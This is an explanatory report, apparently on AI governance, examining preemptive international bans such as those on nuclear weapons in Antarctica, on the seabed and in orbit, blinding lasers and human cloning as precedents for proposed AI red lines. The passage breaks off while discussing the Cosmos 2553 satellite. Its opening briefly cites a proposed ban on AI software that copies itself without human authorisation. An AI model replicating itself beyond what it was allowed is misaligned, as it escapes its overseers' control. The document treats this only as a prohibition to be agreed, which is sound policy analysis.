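# Preemptive International Bans on Emerging Technologies as Precedents for AI Red Lines

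## What a preemptive ban is and the legal forms it can take

A preemptive ban is an international prohibition that states agree on before a technology is widely deployed, though prototypes or isolated uses may already exist. The practice goes back at least to 1868, when states meeting in St Petersburg renounced small explosive bullets, a recent invention that armies had hardly used. Later agreements cover nuclear weapons in orbit, weather modification as a weapon, lasers built to blind, human cloning, and heritable changes to human DNA. Some of these are binding treaties, while others are resolutions or appeals that states have no legal duty to follow.

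Interest in preemptive bans has grown with the campaign for AI red lines, which are internationally agreed prohibitions on a specific AI use, capability or behaviour. Civil society groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asking governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Some of their examples restrict people, such as a ban on giving an AI system nuclear launch authority, while others restrict the system itself, such as a ban on software that copies itself without human authorisation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes requiring developers to prove in advance that a system will not cross a red line.

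Advocates cite earlier bans to answer the most common objection, that rival powers will never agree to give up something useful. The Global Call's organisers point to agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union both joined at the height of the Cold War.

### Three degrees of preemption

Most of the agreements on the campaign's list were not preemptive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty all dealt with weapons that armies already held, and the Montreal Protocol dealt with ozone-depleting chemicals already in refrigerators and spray cans. The 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning is the only one that clearly came before the technology. Agreements that did come early vary a good deal in how early they came, so it helps to separate three degrees.

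In the purest case, the banned technology does not yet exist. A 1997 European convention came close to this when it prohibited altering the genome of a person's descendants, fifteen years before biologists showed that the CRISPR system could cut DNA at a chosen site. Laboratories had been inserting genes into mouse embryos since the early 1980s, but nobody could yet edit a human embryo precisely.

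In other cases prototypes existed. Blinding lasers were "still in development" when states banned them in 1995, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, but they were on the verge of full-scale production. After the vote, China's delegate welcomed the ban as the first to prohibit an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it.

The loosest degree of preemption covers technologies that someone had used on a small scale before the ban. American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972, trying to lengthen the monsoon and wash out supply routes, and the treaty against environmental warfare followed in 1977.

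Bans tied to a place fit this scale badly. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union already had large numbers of nuclear warheads, and the treaties on Antarctica, orbit and the seabed did not require them to give up any. The treaties kept weapons out of places where no state had yet put them, so they were preemptive only with respect to where weapons were deployed. AI red lines would be preemptive in much the same limited sense, because AI systems are already in wide use and a prohibition can come early only for a particular use or behaviour.

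A ban also requires an agreement between states. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases in which governments dropped promising technologies for other reasons, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas warns that such cases are easy to miss because weapons nobody built receive little attention, and that people who do notice them tend to assume the technology would never have worked. Preemptive bans are hard to assess for a similar reason, since the absence of a prohibited weapon doesn't show that the prohibition contributed to it.

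### How a state takes on an obligation

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties. It entered into force in January 1980 and applies only to treaties that states conclude after it takes effect for them, so it does not directly govern the older agreements on Antarctica, orbit, the seabed or environmental warfare. It is still a good guide to them because its rules, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, grew out of long practice that states had come to accept as binding custom.

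Signing a treaty usually commits a state to little. It signals that the state is willing to proceed toward ratification. In the meantime, the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but has never ratified it, so it is not a party.

A state accepts a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, and the gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home. A multilateral treaty commonly enters into force, or begins to bind the states that have ratified it, once a fixed number have done so. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, after ratification by five governments, which had to include Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Requiring ratification by named states allows any one of them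 to hold up the whole treaty.

A reservation lets a state join a treaty while excluding or altering a provision for itself. When France and Britain joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, both reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, so for them the protocol banned only first use. States may not make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and some treaties allow no reservations.

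The consensus rule applies earlier, when states are deciding whether to adopt a text or even to discuss one. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless states choose another rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, works by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. In November 2015 its members had to decide by consensus whether to keep discussing autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2015) explained beforehand, so a single objection would have stopped the talks.

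### The legal forms, from strongest to weakest

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, but its rules can also bind other states as customary law if states in general follow them and regard them as law. A state can leave a treaty under its exit clause, if it has one. The Outer Space Treaty requires one year's notice, while the Seabed Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that prompted the decision. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. The 1977 convention on environmental warfare, for example, has unlimited duration and no exit clause.

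The law offers less against a breach. If one party commits a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the others may unanimously suspend or end it, either with the offender alone or among all parties. A state specially affected by the breach may, on its own, suspend the treaty towards the offender. Under a treaty where one material breach radically changes every party's position, such as a disarmament agreement, any party may suspend its own obligations. For a weapons ban, all of these remedies release states from the ban. The Vienna Convention rules them out for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so that abuses by one army do not entitle another to commit its own. Some arms treaties add a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold a veto.

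A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty, and it has the same legal force. It ranks lower here only because a state can join the parent treaty and stay out of the protocol. Each CCW protocol, for example, binds only the states that accept it, and takes effect six months after twenty states have done so. Withdrawal from one takes a year, and a state that is fighting a war when the year runs out remains bound until the war ends. The law on breach is the same as for any other treaty.

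A COP decision is a decision by a treaty's conference of the parties, the periodic meeting of its member states. It takes effect on adoption, without ratification, and applies only to members, so the biodiversity convention's decisions on geoengineering and gene drives do not extend to the United States, which has not joined. COP decisions do not normally bind members either, though there are exceptions. The Montreal Protocol, for example, lets its parties tighten certain limits by binding decision. A state that dislikes a non-binding decision can legally ignore it without withdrawing from anything, though other members may complain, or it can press for different wording at the next meeting. Such a decision can still carry some legal weight, because anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements among the parties about its meaning, and a COP decision may count as one.

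The UN General Assembly adopts a declaration by vote, and the declaration addresses every member state, including those that voted against it. It creates no treaty obligation, so there is no procedure for leaving it and no legal consequence for ignoring it. The 2005 declaration on human cloning passed with 34 states opposed. The Global Call's organisers list it as an example of states "establish[ing] binding rules", although they more accurately describe the text itself as a norm.

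A document is legally binding if its parties intended to create legal obligations, whatever its title. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong were both binding treaties. Some nonbinding texts have also gained legal force over time. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, now count as customary law.

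A voluntary moratorium is the weakest form. Scientists, funders or companies often declare one without government involvement. It takes effect when they announce it, and anyone can drop out at will. A person who breaks it loses reputation and perhaps funding, but faces legal penalties only if national law also forbids the act. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The pause lasted until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines.

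"Moratorium" describes how long a halt is meant to last, and a halt with an end date can still be binding. For example, in 1899 states at The Hague agreed to a five-year prohibition on launching explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". They adopted a renewal in 1907, and the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* treats it as a current legal question for the United States now that armies are again interested in attack balloons.

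### The cases

Where the table gives two years, the second is the year of entry into force. The last row covers a ban that campaigners have sought but states have so far only discussed.

| Prohibited activity | Date | Legal form | State of the technology at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | 1959 (1961) | Treaty | Nuclear weapons deployed elsewhere, none in Antarctica |
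| Nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967 | Treaty | Warheads and rockets in service, no known warhead in orbit |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 1971 (1972) | Treaty | Warheads in service, none known on the seabed |
| Environmental modification as a weapon | 1977 (1978) | Treaty | Wartime cloud seeding, 1967 to 1972 |
| Blinding laser weapons | 1995 (1998) | Protocol to the CCW | Prototypes, close to full-scale production |
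| Heritable genome editing | 1997 (1999) | European treaty | Gene transfer in animals, no precise method for human embryos |
| Human cloning | 2005 | UN declaration | Cloned mammals, no confirmed human birth |
| Geoengineering | 2010 | COP decision | Small ocean-fertilisation trials |
| Heritable genome editing | From 2015 | Calls for a voluntary moratorium | Laboratory embryos edited in 2015, first known births in 2018 |
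| Gene drives | 2018 | COP decision | Laboratory organisms, no field release |
| Autonomous weapons | Talks since 2013 | Proposed protocol or treaty | Precursors in existence when talks began |

### What early timing gains and costs

A ban adopted before a technology is widely deployed leaves little to dismantle. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, states had to destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks, and they finished only in 2023. The ban on blinding lasers needed no such programme. People also come to depend on a technology in wide use, including manufacturers with orders to fill and officers who have trained around it, and a ban has to override them or pay them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol ended up paying, through a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitute chemicals.

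Human Rights Watch (2016) used this reasoning to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before they enter military arsenals. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross later pressed for a binding agreement on such weapons by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) also wants new rules but rejects the laser ban as a precedent. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, she objected that Human Rights Watch had failed to deal with crucial differences between that ban and the one it was proposing.

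A preemptive ban is negotiated before the technology's harms are known. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is young and easy to control, and that by the time the harm is clear, the technology has become hard to control. Negotiators had already faced this problem in 1899, when Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate at The Hague, opposed a ban on gas shells, arguing in part that the shells did not exist yet and so nobody could show that they were inhumane. Campaigners against an unbuilt weapon have no victims to point to, so they have to use evidence from other weapons. Opponents of blinding lasers, for example, used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

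People who draft an early ban also have to guess what form the technology will take. The 1868 declaration covered exploding bullets. Within a few decades armies had bullets that caused similar wounds by expanding inside the body without exploding, and it took another declaration in 1899 to cover them. The delegates who banned bombing from balloons knew they were guessing. They objected to its inaccuracy but expected better airships soon, so they limited the ban to five years. Too few major powers ratified its renewal, and in November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya.

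## Bans tied to a place: Antarctica and the seabed

A ban tied to a place restricts only where states put a weapon, so its drafters have to define the area, decide who may inspect it, and deal with any state that claims part of it. Article IV of both the Antarctic Treaty and the Seabed Treaty sets ownership disputes aside. Foreign inspectors may enter any Antarctic station at any time, but no state has a right to open a structure that another state has placed on the seabed.

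### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

By the 1940s seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, and a year later the British dismantled Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them. Most countries do not recognise any of the claims, according to the CIA's *Photos of Antarctica*.

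The Cold War made the quarrel more dangerous. The US Navy sent about 4,700 men to Antarctica in 1946 and 1947, partly to train for war in polar conditions. Australian ministers feared Soviet missile or submarine bases after Soviet scientists set up stations in the sector that Australia claimed. Those stations were part of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint research programme that gave President Eisenhower an opportunity to propose a treaty. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes how he invited the twelve countries that had done Antarctic research during the programme to Washington, where they signed the treaty on 1 December 1959.

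Under Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), a state does not give up its own claim by signing, or recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A government therefore gains no legal title by building a base, and a claimant loses none by letting a rival build on land it considers its own. This removed one of the main reasons for sending soldiers, since much of the military activity on the Antarctic Peninsula had been meant to show occupation.

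Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Soldiers and military equipment may still be used to support science, which is why the Argentine and Chilean armed forces can run bases there. Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions, including any meant for engineering, and the disposal of radioactive waste. It does not ban reactors, and the US Navy ran one at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972. The treaty applies south of 60 degrees south, but Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas, so a submarine carrying nuclear missiles can legally sail there.

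Leaving the treaty is unusually hard. A party may withdraw only if a review conference approves an amendment that then fails to take effect within two years. Any state with decision-making rights has been able to call such a conference since 1991, and none has. The treaty also survived the 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, two of the rival claimants, but the fighting stayed north of the treaty area.

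### What inspectors can and cannot see

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station, installation and piece of equipment, and to ships and aircraft where they load or unload. States may also inspect from the air. They must announce their expeditions and stations in advance, along with any military personnel they send. Inspectors are citizens of the state that appoints them, and only that state has jurisdiction over them while they are in Antarctica. Press and McGee call the inspection system a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection of its facilities in other arms talks throughout the period.

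The right to inspect belongs to the consultative parties, which are the twelve original signatories and later members that carry out substantial research. The treaty had 56 parties, 29 of them consultative, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023). One count puts the number of inspections from 1962 onward at 386, carried out by 23 of those 29 states. It probably treats each station or ship visited as a separate inspection, since Australia has sent out inspectors only 12 times since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

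Inspection coverage is uneven, mainly because ships and aircraft are expensive and the weather is bad. Thirty nations operated 76 stations in 2020, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. That year Australian inspectors visited six facilities, four of which had never been inspected. They also visited Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, where the last inspection was in 1983. By contrast, Australian and American teams both inspected South Korea's Jang Bogo station and China's site on Inexpressible Island. HSToday, a security news site, described the American team as the first the United States had sent since 2012. A working paper at the 2017 session of the ATCM, the regular meeting of the consultative parties, recorded complaints from Argentina and South Africa about uneven coverage.

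No inspection is known to have uncovered a weapon or a fortification, and the 2020 visits found "a high level of compliance", according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*. This is fairly good evidence that nobody has built a military base, because a base needs buildings, fuel and regular supply ships, which are hard to hide from other states' expeditions. It is weaker evidence against smaller violations, since Press and McGee note that inspectors usually give notice, for safety reasons, and that some facilities have never been inspected.

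The current disputes concern dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military applications. A dish that collects data from weather satellites can also receive signals for an army, and ground stations that make satellite navigation more accurate for ships also make it more accurate for missiles. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that China's new station on Inexpressible Island could intercept other countries' satellite communications and track rocket launches from Australia and New Zealand. China says the station is for research.

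Australian and American inspectors visited the site in 2020, before China built the main station, but a later visit might not settle the matter. An inspector can see an antenna and which way it points, but not who uses the data after it leaves Antarctica. It is also unclear whether military use of the data would break the treaty, since Article I prohibits military "measures" without defining them, and several governments operate similar equipment. Press and McGee report the criticism that inspection cannot detect covert militarisation but do not judge it. They recommend more aerial inspection and new airborne technology, which would help inspectors reach neglected stations but would not show where a station's data goes.

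### The ban on mining

The consultative parties added a second preemptive ban, on mining, in 1991. Oil prices had risen sharply in the 1970s, and governments worried that a discovery in Antarctica would reopen the quarrel over territory. They spent six years negotiating rules for mining, and in 1988 adopted a convention that would have permitted it under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to sign in 1989, after a campaign by environmental groups, and the convention never entered into force.

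States replaced it with the much stricter Protocol on Environmental Protection, which they signed in Madrid in October 1991. Article 7 prohibits every activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Nobody had mined in Antarctica when the protocol entered into force in January 1998.

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, although people often say that it expires in 2048. Until January 2048, changing it requires the agreement of every consultative party. After that, any one of them may call a review conference, where an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had consultative status in 1991. To take effect, the amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26 of those states. Any amendment to the mining ban must also come with a binding system for deciding whether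 a mining project is acceptable.

A large group of states in favour of mining could still leave the protocol if a single state blocked an amendment to allow it. If a conference adopts an amendment and it has not entered into force three years later, any party may withdraw with two years' notice. But most of the 26 would first have to vote for mining, so one dissatisfied state could not use this route alone.

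The exception for research is a more immediate problem. Russian state geologists have surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for oil and gas, and Moscow calls the work science. A seismic survey looks much the same whether its purpose is to study the Earth's crust or to find oil, so other governments have to judge Russia's intentions.

### The seabed treaty and its exclusions

Worry about weapons on the ocean floor grew in the 1960s, and in 1967 the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the peaceful use of the seabed. Both superpowers wanted some kind of ban but disagreed over how to verify it, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*.

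They also disagreed about how much to prohibit. The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have banned all military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore and opened installations there to inspection. The American draft, two months later, covered only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but applied from 3 miles out. Washington wanted the narrower ban to protect its network of underwater microphones, which tracked Soviet submarines. In October the two governments presented a joint draft that combined the narrower American prohibition with the Soviet 12-mile limit.

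The General Assembly approved the final text in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, as NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* records. Peru and El Salvador voted against it, and Ecuador abstained. All three claimed rights over the sea out to 200 miles. France also abstained and has never joined.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reproduces the treaty as *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971). Article I prohibits placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed, along with structures "specifically designed for storing, testing or using" them. This leaves out a good deal:

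- **Coastal waters.** A state may put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own shore.
- **Submarines.** The treaty covers weapons that a state places on the seabed, and a submarine is a ship. The American government told the Senate that this held even when a submarine was anchored or resting on the bottom. A nuclear torpedo moving through the water is likewise outside the ban.
- **Conventional military equipment.** Armies may lay sensors, cables and ordinary mines. The ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet*, an investigation by an international network of journalists, describes a Russian system called Harmony, which uses seabed sensors to detect approaching submarines.

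Article V commits the parties to keep negotiating on further measures against a seabed arms race, but no further treaty followed.

Article III lets each party verify compliance by observing other parties' activities on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, provided it does not interfere with them. A party that still has reasonable doubts must consult the state responsible. If that fails, it notifies the other parties, and they cooperate on any further procedures they agree on, which may include inspection. As a last resort, a party can go to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Inspecting an object therefore requires its owner's cooperation, unless nobody can tell who owns it, in which case the state that found it may inspect it after inviting others in the region to take part.

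Parties to the Seabed Treaty held review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and none recorded a violation. The treaty has no inspectorate, so the parties relied mostly on governments' own assurances and whatever a few navies had noticed. They have held no review conference after 1989, although Article VII calls for reviews to consider new technology and underwater robots have changed greatly since then.

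### Reports of Russian missiles on the seabed

In May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia was developing a ballistic missile that could lie on the seabed several hundred metres down and be launched remotely. *Russia's secret "Skythen" project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) summarises their evidence. NATO calls the missile Skif and believes it is a modified Sineva, a missile that Russian submarines already carry. Western intelligence services have been watching the Zvezdochka, a 96-metre ship with heavy cranes, which they think could install the launchers. In 2017 Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's aerospace forces, told a Russian news agency that Skif missiles were already in the arsenal.

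The report is plausible, but its central claims come from unnamed intelligence officials. NATO and the Russian defence ministry declined to comment, and Russia's embassy in Berlin said it knew nothing about the matter. According to *Putin ar pregăti amplasarea de rachete nucleare pe fundul mării*, from Romania's Antena 3, inventors registered Russian patents for similar technology in the late 1990s and tests took place some years ago, but it is unclear whether Russia has deployed anything.

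Even the nature of the weapon is uncertain. Covert Shores' *Pr.20183 Akademik Aleksandrov connected to Poseidon/Skif project*, by an analyst who works from public images, links Skif to Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, but calls its method of deployment a matter of speculation. Coverage in several countries adds less confirmation than it seems to, because most of it repeats the German investigation. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) warn in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that claims about Russian forces are often repeated in this way, and that the repetition can inflate estimates.

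The project would break the treaty only if the missiles are more than 12 miles from the coast, outside Russia's territorial waters. Antena 3 places them in territorial waters, where the deployment would be legal and other states would have no right under Article III to observe it. Euromaidan Press places them in "Russian waters," which can also mean the zone of up to 200 miles in which Russia controls fishing and drilling, where the treaty prohibits such weapons beyond the 12-mile limit. Nothing published so far shows a missile that far out.

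### What states gave up

Sceptics object that states accepted these bans because they did not want what they were giving up. This is largely true of the seabed treaty. In the early 1960s engineers at General Dynamics, an American arms manufacturer, designed Orca, a capsule that would hold a missile on the seabed and float up to launch it. According to The Maritime Executive's *Russia May Have Revived the Idea of a Seabed Ballistic Missile Launcher* (2026), they tested it successfully at quarter scale and expected each missile to cost about a tenth as much as one on a submarine. The US Navy chose submarines anyway, years before the treaty talks began. By 1969 the Soviet Union was also building modern missile submarines, which are harder to find than fixed launchers because they move. In the talks, the Soviet Union dropped its demand to clear the American microphones from the seabed, and the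 United States accepted a 12-mile limit instead of a 3-mile one.

The Pentagon studied the Orca concept again in 1980, and the German broadcasters attribute its rejection to technical problems. The military could not easily send data to missiles on the seabed, or test them, without revealing where they were. But both countries returned to the option, so it evidently had some value. The treaty also makes it less attractive, since a launcher that must stay within 12 miles of the coast has far less ocean to hide in.

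States gave up somewhat more in Antarctica. No government is known to have had firm plans to station nuclear weapons there, and the continent is far from the targets that mattered to either superpower. But the United States gave up the chance to claim territory its expeditions had explored, and accepted a permanent Soviet presence it had earlier tried to prevent. Opponents in the Senate objected on these grounds, and the Senate approved ratification by 66 votes to 21 in 1960. The United States had also wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, but Argentina and other southern countries, worried about fallout, pressed for the ban in Article V. The Soviet Union opened its stations to foreign inspectors, though the stations held few secrets. The claimant states probably gave up the most, because they had to let rivals build on land they regarded as their own.

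The objection is weakest for the mining ban. Nobody had found a deposit worth extracting, but governments had just spent six years writing rules to permit mining, so many of them clearly wanted to keep the option.

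## The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, four years before the seabed treaty, states agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The treaty covered a region that long-range missiles cross and where both superpowers already had spy satellites. Its limits on military activity are stricter for the Moon than for orbit, and it gives nobody a right to inspect satellites. Nobody has shown that any state has violated the orbital ban, but since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of preparing to violate it.

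### From Starfish Prime to a treaty

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The electromagnetic pulse knocked out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,500 kilometres away. The explosion also released huge numbers of electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Satellites absorbed more radiation each time they passed through the belt. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) counts at least eight damaged satellites among the 24 that were in orbit or were launched in the following weeks. One was Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the day after the test. In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union exploded five smaller warheads at high altitude over Kazakhstan, the largest of them 300 kilotons.

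Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had put a nuclear warhead into orbit. The Starfish Prime warhead went up on a missile and exploded on the way down, and the Soviet tests worked in much the same way. In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but does not prohibit stationing a warhead in orbit.

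The Soviet Union had refused any separate agreement on space unless the United States closed its missile bases abroad, but it dropped that condition after the test ban. In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government wanted to ban nuclear weapons from orbit, and the United States replied that it had no intention of putting any there. On 17 October the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The resolution included no way to verify compliance. American officials accepted it because they thought their tracking stations could detect launches and objects in orbit, although tracking an object does not show what is inside it.

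Both superpowers proposed a treaty in June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States soon accepted the wider scope. Negotiators put the 1963 wording into Article IV almost unchanged and again included no way to verify the orbital ban. According to Huber, no technology for inspecting satellites in orbit seemed available at the time, and inspecting them on the ground would have risked exposing secret reconnaissance satellites.

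### What Article IV prohibits

The parties undertake "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also may not install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way, so a warhead orbiting the Moon or the Sun would be illegal too.

The word "place" determines when a breach occurs. A state breaks the rule once a satellite carrying a warhead reaches orbit, even if the state never intends to explode the warhead. It does not break the rule by designing, building or storing such a satellite, or by launching it with a dummy warhead.

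The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. Governments usually rely on a definition that a UN commission drew up in 1948, which covers nuclear explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. A nuclear reactor is not a weapon under this definition, so the Soviet Union did not breach Article IV by powering radar satellites with reactors. When one of these satellites, Cosmos 954, accidentally scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada sought compensation. American laboratories studied an X-ray laser in the 1980s that would have drawn its energy from a nuclear explosion. The treaty would have prohibited keeping it in orbit, and some of its supporters proposed launching it only after an attack had begun.

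The ban goes much further on the Moon and other celestial bodies than in orbit. Article IV reserves them "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon, in language close to that of the Antarctic Treaty. Soldiers may take part in scientific work there, as in Antarctica. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to visits by other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. None of these rules applies in orbit, so a satellite may carry a conventional gun that would be illegal on a lunar base.

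Countries gave up little by accepting the stricter rule for the Moon in 1967, when nobody had yet landed there. A similar rule for orbit would have raised the question of what to do about military satellites, which the United States and the Soviet Union relied on to count each other's missiles.

### What Article IV leaves out

Ballistic missiles are the largest omission. An intercontinental missile climbs to around 1,200 kilometres, higher than many satellites, but it falls back to Earth without entering orbit. The same applies to a missile that carries a nuclear warhead up to destroy a satellite. The United States had such missiles ready on Johnston Island, in the Pacific, when it signed the treaty, and did not close the programme until 1975.

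Conventional weapons are also legal. The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from below. Weapons in orbit are harder to identify, because a satellite that can approach another to repair it could also ram it. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes of such weapons in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four in orbits matching those of American national security satellites. Troy Meink, the U.S. Air Force secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States had placed a weapon in orbit but did not disclose what it can do, according to a Greek account of Bloomberg's reporting (myportal.gr's *«Η Ρωσία θα εκτοξεύσει πυρηνικό όπλο στο διάστημα»*). Article IV permits the weapon unless it is a weapon of mass destruction.

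### The Soviet missile that stopped short of an orbit

While diplomats were drafting the treaty, Soviet engineers were testing a missile that came very close to what the treaty would prohibit. The fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS, used a large rocket to put a warhead into a low orbit about 150 kilometres up. Before the warhead completed an orbit, a braking rocket slowed it so that it fell on its target.

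A warhead sent through orbit had two advantages over one on an ordinary missile. It could approach from any direction, including from the south over Antarctica, while the main American warning radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England, faced north. It also flew low, so a radar in its path would detect it late. But it was smaller and less accurate, which made the system more useful against bomber bases and command posts than against missile silos. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the think tank FPRI, describes the system as a way for the Soviet Union to get around the missile defences the United States was beginning to develop.

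The Soviet Union began tests in 1965 and carried out nine in 1967, one of them two days before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature and two in the weeks after it entered into force. The system entered service in 1968, and the first of an eventual 18 missiles went on duty the next year, in silos at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced the programme on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He argued that it did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete a full orbit and the tests had probably not carried a nuclear warhead.

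The first of these arguments is disputable. Article IV does not mention a complete orbit, and a FOBS warhead travels at orbital speed, so it would keep circling the Earth if its braking rocket failed. Moscow itself named many of the test vehicles as part of its Cosmos satellite series. But the treaty's words "place" and "station" suggest leaving a weapon in space, and a FOBS warhead only passes through.

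McNamara's second argument is stronger, and would hold even if his reading of "orbit" were wrong. The missiles sat in silos on the ground, so as long as the tests used dummy warheads, the Soviet Union would have put a nuclear weapon into orbit only by starting a nuclear war. By then, a breach of the Outer Space Treaty would have mattered little. The ban therefore could not have stopped the Soviet Union from having the system.

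Washington also had policy reasons to avoid an accusation. It had just persuaded the Senate to approve the treaty unanimously, and McNamara was resisting pressure to build a large missile defence. He played down the threat, saying that the United States had studied the same idea years earlier and rejected it. New radars and, from the early 1970s, satellites that detected the heat of a launch removed most of the surprise.

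When the superpowers wanted to ban fractional orbital bombardment systems (FOBS), they wrote a separate rule. The 1979 SALT II treaty prohibited developing, testing or deploying systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". The treaty never entered into force, but the Soviet Union took its FOBS missiles out of service by 1983. The 1991 START treaty contained a similar ban, which lapsed when the treaty expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, did not renew the ban.

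Interest in weapons like FOBS has since returned. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that flew most of the way around the world before gliding to Earth. American officials compared it to FOBS, while China described the flight as a test of a reusable spacecraft. FPRI finds that the return of American missile defence has led Russia to invest in similar ways around it. In May 2026 Russia successfully tested Sarmat, a heavy missile that President Putin said in 2018 could attack over either pole. Article IV, as Washington read it in 1967, does not prohibit any of these systems.

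### Cosmos 2553 and the vetoed resolution

The current dispute began with Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, weeks before it invaded Ukraine. Anyone with a suitable radar can measure its orbit, which is about 2,000 kilometres up, inside a belt of natural radiation that other satellites avoid. The Russian defence ministry said the satellite was there to test equipment under radiation and bombardment by charged particles.

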